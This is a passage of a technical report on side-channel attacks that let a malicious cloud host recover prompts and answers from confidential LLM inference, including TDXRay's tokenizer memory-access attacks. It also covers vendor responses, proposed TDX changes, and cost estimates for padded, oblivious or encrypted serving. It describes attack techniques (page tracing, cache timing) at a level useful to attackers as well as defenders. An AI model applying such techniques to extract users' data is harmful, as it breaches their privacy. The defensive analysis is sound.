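Hornetz and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure offers confidential virtual machines and GPUs for private inference, and that Anthropic has developed trusted loaders for running models in virtual machines, but they do not describe how either company handles lengths, timing or access patterns. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes Anthropic's claim that its proposed enclave "includes protections against physical attacks" and criticises Microsoft's marketing for not mentioning that TEE makers exclude such attacks from their threat models. Neither point concerns access patterns.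 Microsoft's padding of streamed replies protects users from network eavesdroppers but not from the host.

The table summarises the three services with more detailed public accounts:

| Service | Message lengths | Timing | Access patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | not discussed in the 2026 announcement | not discussed in the 2026 announcement | side channels in scope, with the host's software trusted |
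| Google Private AI Compute | no padding when audited | auditors found that timing could identify users | not in Google's brief, and AMD platform not audited |
| Meta Private Processing | replies not padded when audited, some internal sizes hidden | not in the 2025 threat model | AMD's exclusion acknowledged, tokenizer flagged by auditors |

### Intel's response to TDXRay

In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI that a malicious host could recover prompts from the tokenizer's memory accesses. Intel said publicly in April 2026 that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. In May, AMD said the techniques were already known and outside its threat model. It advised developers to use constant-time algorithms and avoid secret-dependent data accesses where appropriate.

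Intel had responded similarly to T-Time, an earlier attack on TDX that measures the time between a guest's page faults. According to *T-time attack analysis*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, Intel replied "no further actions required", while the maintainers of the affected libraries fixed their code.

Hornetz and colleagues agree that software can help, and they built an oblivious map for the tokenizer's vocabulary. But they regard this as a short-term solution and also want Intel to improve the hardware. Five of the nine researchers had Google affiliations, so the dispute is not simply between academics and chip makers.

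### What software would have to rewrite

Intel's position has clear advantages. If a program's access pattern is the same for every prompt, an attacker can't learn anything about the prompt from that pattern, whether with TDXRay's four techniques or with similar ones not yet discovered. The fix also works on AMD's processors and on machines already in use.

The difficulty is the amount of code involved. In cryptography, the secret usually passes through a few small routines. In a language model service, the prompt or the answer may affect the access pattern of all these parts:

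- the tokenizer, including the merge loop, for which Lee and colleagues have only outlined a fix
- the embedding lookup, if the CPU performs it
- any layers on the CPU that skip neurons or experts
- mathematical routines on the CPU that branch on their operands, such as exponentials
- the detokenizer
- the programs around the model, such as the server that parses Google's incoming requests and the safety modules that check its responses.

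The programs around the model may be the hardest to rewrite, because parsers and text filters typically branch on the text they read. A system such as Obelix could transform them automatically, but would probably make them hundreds of times slower. Zhang and colleagues, who built SNPeek, call constant-time code impractical for general software and recommend defences designed for each workload.

Meta hides the size of the traffic to its classifiers, but if the coordinating program has even one branch that runs different code when a classifier flags a message, a host that traces the program's memory pages might still learn the result.

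### What hardware changes would leave open

Hornetz and colleagues propose two main changes to TDX, and another Flashbots forum post, *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, argues for a third. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on TDX.

The first would change how the cache labels data. TDX gives each guest its own encryption key and adds the key's identifier to the guest's physical addresses. The cache currently cannot hold two lines with the same physical address but different identifiers, so when the host tries to read a guest's address, the time this takes reveals whether the guest's data is in the cache. If the cache's tags included the key identifier, both lines could coexist and this timing difference would disappear.

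The host and guest would still compete for cache space, so Prime+Probe would still work. It reveals less about each access, but similarly coarse observations were enough to reconstruct most answers in the controlled detokenizer tests. A host could probably create conditions similar to those in the tests, because it controls what runs on each core.

The second change would let a guest mark pages that the host cannot block. Hypervisors block pages to reclaim memory or move a guest to another machine, but a model server with a fixed amount of memory may need neither. Llama 3.2's vocabulary spreads its 128,256 entries over 2,175 pages, so a page trace narrows each lookup to about 59 tokens on average. Unblockable pages would prevent these traces, including the ones that Jo and colleagues used to find active neurons. They would not stop cache attacks or, if a guest loads weights from disk as needed,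 hide which disk sectors it reads.

This change might not require new chips, because the blocking commands are part of the TDX Module, software that Intel signs and can update. Intel has changed TDX for a similar reason before. After researchers defeated its first defence against single-stepping, Intel introduced another that counts how many instructions the guest has run.

The Flashbots post proposes that TDX notify the guest whenever the host has interrupted it. Intel added a comparable feature, AEX-Notify, to SGX in 2023. When the guest resumes, a handler could do one of three things:

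1. Load the pages the program may need, so that later accesses do not cause faults.
2. Clear sensitive data from the cache.
3. Stop the program if there have been too many interruptions.

Loading every page the tokenizer might need would mean accessing all 2,175 vocabulary pages after each interruption. Stopping the program could come too late, because TDXRay needs only one observation of a prompt. Under observation, the tokenizer took an average of 62 milliseconds to process a question for Llama 3.2. The guest would be more likely to detect the preparation, which took hours and made inference roughly ten times slower. But notifications would not reveal an observer who watches the cache from another core without interrupting the guest.

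None of these changes would hide message lengths, the number of generation steps or how long each GPU kernel runs. They also would not help users of AMD machines unless AMD made similar changes.

Software and hardware fixes therefore complement each other. Services could first make lookups in the tokenizer's and detokenizer's tables oblivious, since each one can directly reveal a piece of the text. Intel could restrict page blocking, which would also give some protection to the parsers and filters that nobody is likely to rewrite soon.

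### Changes since the disclosure

None of the providers appears to have announced an oblivious tokenizer since November 2025. Apple made its statement about side channels when it moved to TDX in 2026, but it does not connect the statement with TDXRay. Meta has updated its white paper twice, and in the October 2026 version it leaves cache attacks to compensating controls and software design.

The summary site sysdesign-wiki quotes a Google post from May 2026 that cites SNPeek and TDXRay as examples of how side channels can undermine TEEs. The post describes a different service, which collects statistics from users' devices and adds cryptography to the TEE so that privacy does not depend on the hardware alone. Language models are much harder to protect this way. Current methods for computing on hidden data can handle simple tasks, such as generating a digital signature, but Anderson and colleagues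 estimate that modern AI inference needs millions to billions of times more computation.

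## What would full input-independence cost a language model service?

None of these providers has published the cost of stronger protection, and no one appears to have added up the separate costs for a whole language model service. The figures below are original estimates based on published measurements and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Under full input-independence, the strictest target, every request looks the same to the host, other customers and a network eavesdropper. The service pads every prompt and answer to a fixed maximum length, runs every expert on every token, gives up speculative decoding and prefix caching, and reserves slots that stay idle when their users have nothing to run.

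### Real prompt and answer lengths

In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a record of 6.12 billion requests to Chutes, a commercial platform that mostly runs open models. The totals give an average of 5,847 tokens per prompt and 412 per answer. Prompts range from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, and most answers from 10 to 1,000. A prompt cap of 131,072 tokens would therefore fit nearly every prompt.

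For answers, 4,096 tokens is a reasonable cap. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of other production workloads, found that the remaining length of an answer does not depend on how long the answer already is. If that held exactly for answers averaging 412 tokens, about one in 21,000 would exceed 4,096 tokens, while one in 12 would exceed 1,024. The real share above the cap is probably higher, because the Chutes record mixes models with very different typical lengths. Most outputs from coding agents would also fit, because agents often stop to call tools, which keeps each output short. In *TraceLab* (2026), the median output was 252 tokens for Claude and 184 for Codex, and 99% of outputs were no longer than a few thousand tokens.

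### The cost of each measure

This estimate uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token, choosing 6 of 256 experts in every layer. In the first three layers, the choice depends only on the token's ID, so an observer who saw which experts ran there could look up the likely tokens in a table.

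Running all 256 experts for each token instead of 6 multiplies the expert arithmetic by $E/k = 256/6$, or about 43. The rest of the model does not change, so the total arithmetic grows by a factor of $284/13$, or about 22. The model can draft one extra token per step, so giving up speculative decoding at most doubles the number of steps.

Giving up prefix caching adds more computation when more of the text repeats. In the conversations that Chu and colleagues studied, a shared cache could reuse 40% of the prompt text, so a service without one would process 100 tokens for every 60 it processes with one. The increase would be far larger for coding agents. When the cached text was longer than 256,000 tokens, the Claude agents in *TraceLab* added only about 1,400 new tokens per step on average, so processing everything again would take over 180 times as much work.

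*FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a lower bound on the share of slots that would be idle. In its record of 1.48 billion requests, the busiest 5% of seconds carried between 9.5% and 18% of an hour's requests, or 1.9 to 3.6 times the average rate, depending on the type of model and the time of day. A service that reserved enough slots for those seconds would leave about half to three quarters of its slots idle the rest of the time. Slots reserved for individual users would be idle even more, because one person's requests are less regular than everyone's together.

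| Measure | Extra work | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Pad prompts to 131,072 tokens | 22 times | Nixon and colleagues |
| Pad answers to 4,096 tokens | 9.9 times | Nixon and colleagues |
| Run every expert | 43 times for the experts, 22 times overall | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Give up speculative decoding | up to 2 times | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Give up prefix caching | 1.7 times | Chu and colleagues |
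| Reserve idle slots | 1.9 to 3.6 times | *FineServe* |

The padding factors are likely to grow, because a fixed cap would waste more work as answers get shorter. Nixon and colleagues found that the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 over the year.

### Why the factors do not simply multiply

Multiplying everything in the table, with 43 for the experts, gives at least 60,000. The real cost is much lower because the measures affect different parts of the work. A GPU has to do arithmetic and read data from memory at the same time, and the slower of the two determines how long a step takes:

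$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{4.5\times10^{15}\text{ per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes read}}{8\times10^{12}\text{ per second}}\right)$$

The two speeds are the approximate published peaks of an NVIDIA B200 using 8-bit arithmetic. Arithmetic usually limits prefill, while memory usually limits decode.

Suppose one B200 generates answers for 64 users at once. Its share of time per average request would be:

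| Phase | Ordinary service | Full input-independence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 22 ms | 18.1 s | 830 |
| Decode | 56 ms | 1.4 s | 25 |
| Total | 78 ms | 19.5 s | 250 |

In prefill, the factors for padding, caching and experts multiply to give $22 \times 1.7 \times 22 \approx 820$, and longer attention adds a little more.

Running every expert adds almost no overhead in decode, because an ordinary service with 64 users and two tokens per step already reads about 95% of the experts if routing is uniform. The remaining overhead comes from factors of 9.9 for padding, 2 for speculative decoding and about 1.25 for reading more data per step, mainly from the padded prompts' KV caches.

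That last factor is small only because DeepSeek-V4 compresses its KV cache to about 2% of the size of a common design. With the common design, the 64 padded contexts would need about 1.5 terabytes, far more than one GPU holds, and reading them would make each step about nine times longer. DeepSeek-V4 also saves time in about half its layers by choosing 512 compressed cache entries for each token according to their content. The estimate assumes that an oblivious version reads all the roughly 33,000 entries and masks out the unwanted ones.

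Reserving idle slots raises the total from 250 to between 470 and 900 times the ordinary cost. These figures also depend on GPU efficiency. If prefill ran at 40% of peak speed, as it might in practice, the ratio before reserving idle slots would be about 420 instead of 250.

Prefill accounts for 93% of the GPU time, so a service could save the most by lowering the prompt cap or choosing a different model. A dense model with 70 billion parameters needs only a quarter of the arithmetic required to run every expert in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Mixture-of-experts models normally save computation by running only some of their experts for each token, which full input-independence does not allow.

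### Revealing only bucketed lengths

A weaker target is to reveal only the lengths of the prompt and answer, each rounded up to a power of two. If lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, this rounding adds about 39% to the number of tokens.

With every expert still running and no caching or speculation, an average request takes about 1.2 seconds of GPU time, 15 times the usual amount. Idle slots raise this to between 30 and 55 times the usual amount. Running every expert during prefill now uses by far the most GPU time.

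Giving each expert a fixed capacity during prefill would avoid most of this overhead. With a capacity of 1.6 times the average load, the overhead factor, not counting idle slots, falls from 15 to about 3. But this assumes that tokens are spread nearly evenly across experts, which would not be true for a long mathematics prompt.

### Hiding only access patterns from the host

The target with the least overhead makes only the CPU's table lookups oblivious and relies on the confidential GPU to hide its own memory accesses. The service can keep its caches, batching, mixture-of-experts layers and speculative decoding.

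Running inference in a TEE adds overhead even before any measures for input-independence. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured overheads of less than 10% in throughput and 20% in latency on Intel CPUs, and of 4% to 8% in throughput on H100 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable loss of throughput, but the larger of the two models tested could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

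*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same B200 machine with protection on and off. A well-configured service lost 1% to 3% of its throughput with protection on, while standard software lost 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

Most of the avoidable loss comes from starting GPU programs. Each launch takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because the command is encrypted. In a test with 181 launches per generation step, a step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the software recorded the whole step as a single CUDA graph, which the CPU starts with one command, the loss fell to 4%. This probably also helps privacy, because a host that sees only one launch per step can't time each layer separately, as it could in the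 attack by Hunt and colleagues.

The oblivious tokenizer and detokenizer add little overhead. With OTRO, Lee and colleagues kept throughput within about 2% of an unprotected server's, so the combined loss could be as low as 5%.

That may be optimistic for a faster GPU. At 78 ms per request, one B200 could handle about 13 average requests, or 75,000 prompt tokens, per second. In the OTRO tests with Llama, the CPU could rebuild copies of the table for only about 29,000 tokens per second. A B200 server might therefore need two to three times as much CPU capacity per GPU.

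The table compares the three targets. It assumes that the hardware isolation works and ignores power draw and changes in clock frequency.

| Target | What the host learns | What other customers learn | What an eavesdropper learns | Cost relative to an ordinary service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input-independence | who is connected, and the public caps | nothing | who is connected, and the public caps | 470 to 900 times |
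| Everything except bucketed lengths | when requests arrive, and their length buckets | nothing | when requests arrive, and their length buckets | 30 to 55 times |
| Access patterns only | exact lengths, and the number and timing of steps | server load, and cached text if users share a cache | message sizes and timing | about 1.05 times |

### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can hide the data without requiring trust in the hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot decrypt. In secure multiparty computation, two or more parties each hold a random-looking share of the data and exchange messages to compute the result.

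Both methods are oblivious by construction because they turn the program into a circuit, a fixed list of operations, and the server cannot branch on values it cannot read. However, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) notes that encrypted systems can still leak the sequence length, the batch size and the number of tokens. The circuit's size depends on the prompt's length, so to hide that length the user has to pad the prompt to fit a larger circuit. The end-of-sequence token is also encrypted, so the server cannot detect when the answer ends. Either the user tells it to stop, which reveals the answer's length, or it keeps generating up to the length cap.

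Routing involves the same choice, since the server either sees which experts a token needs or evaluates all of them, which is the simplest solution that Shen and colleagues describe. The padding in *CipherGenome* hides how many tokens each job contains, but not which layer and expert the job belongs to.

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 encrypted systems and projected the costs of four to larger models. Times are per token:

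| System | Method | Measured, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | two parties and a dealer that prepares keys | 23–38 s, excluding preparation | about 2 minutes |
| PUMA (2023) | three parties | 164 s | about 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee (2025) | two parties, with homomorphic encryption | 832 s | about 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS (2025), 32 requests together | homomorphic encryption | 52 s | about 7.6 minutes |
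| NEXUS (2025), one request | homomorphic encryption | about 28 minutes | about 4 hours |

The rows are not a ranking, because the systems rely on different security assumptions and their evaluations measure different things. SIGMA's time, for example, does not account for the 255 to 419 gigabytes of key material for each query. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems was directly comparable.

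Progress in scale has also stalled. The largest dense model run under conventional encryption has 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. CryptoMoE, the mixture-of-experts system by Zhou and colleagues, reached 16.4 billion parameters but activates only about 2.8 billion for each token.

Padding is especially slow under encryption because every extra token needs another run of the circuit. At BumbleBee's speed, an average answer of 412 tokens would take about four days, or 39 days if padded to 4,096 tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Das and colleagues estimate that encrypted inference takes 1,000 to 100,000 times the resources of ordinary inference, before any padding. Even full input-independence in a TEE would probably take fewer resources than encrypted inference, although users would have to trust the hardware.

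### GELO

Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, combine a TEE with ordinary GPUs. The TEE runs most of the model but sends the matrix multiplications that produce the attention queries, keys and values to an untrusted GPU. First it mixes the tokens' vectors, the rows of a matrix $H$, using a fresh secret matrix $A$. The untrusted GPU multiplies the mixture by the weights $W$, and the TEE undoes the mixing:

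$$A^{-1}\big((AH)W\big) = HW.$$

With two tokens, for example, the TEE might send the GPU $2h_1+h_2$ and $h_1+h_2$. The GPU returns both multiplied by $W$. The TEE subtracts the second result from the first to get $h_1W$, then subtracts $h_1W$ from the second to get $h_2W$.

This hides the vectors without encryption, but the protection has no cryptographic proof. If $A$ is a rotation, which is the fastest option, the GPU can still calculate statistical relationships between the columns of $H$. Belikov and Fedotov therefore add about 5% random rows. When these rows had large enough values, the attacks they tried could not recover the original vectors accurately.

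In a test on two GPUs in one machine, the method added 20% to 33% to the time for batches of up to 4,096 tokens and 50% for 8,192, because generating a large secret matrix is slow. A prototype that used three untrusted GPUs for part of the work processed 669 tokens per second, compared with 3,679 when everything ran locally. Moving data between processes took nearly all of the extra time. Belikov and Fedotov consider this an engineering problem that better software could largely solve.

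GELO doesn't provide input-independence by itself. The size of each batch is visible to the untrusted GPU, and the threat model excludes timing and cache attacks. A service could pad every batch to a fixed size, but GELO is least efficient with large batches. GELO also mixes several users' tokens in one batch to make them harder to separate, so the users' requests would still affect each other's timing unless the service also fixed its schedule.
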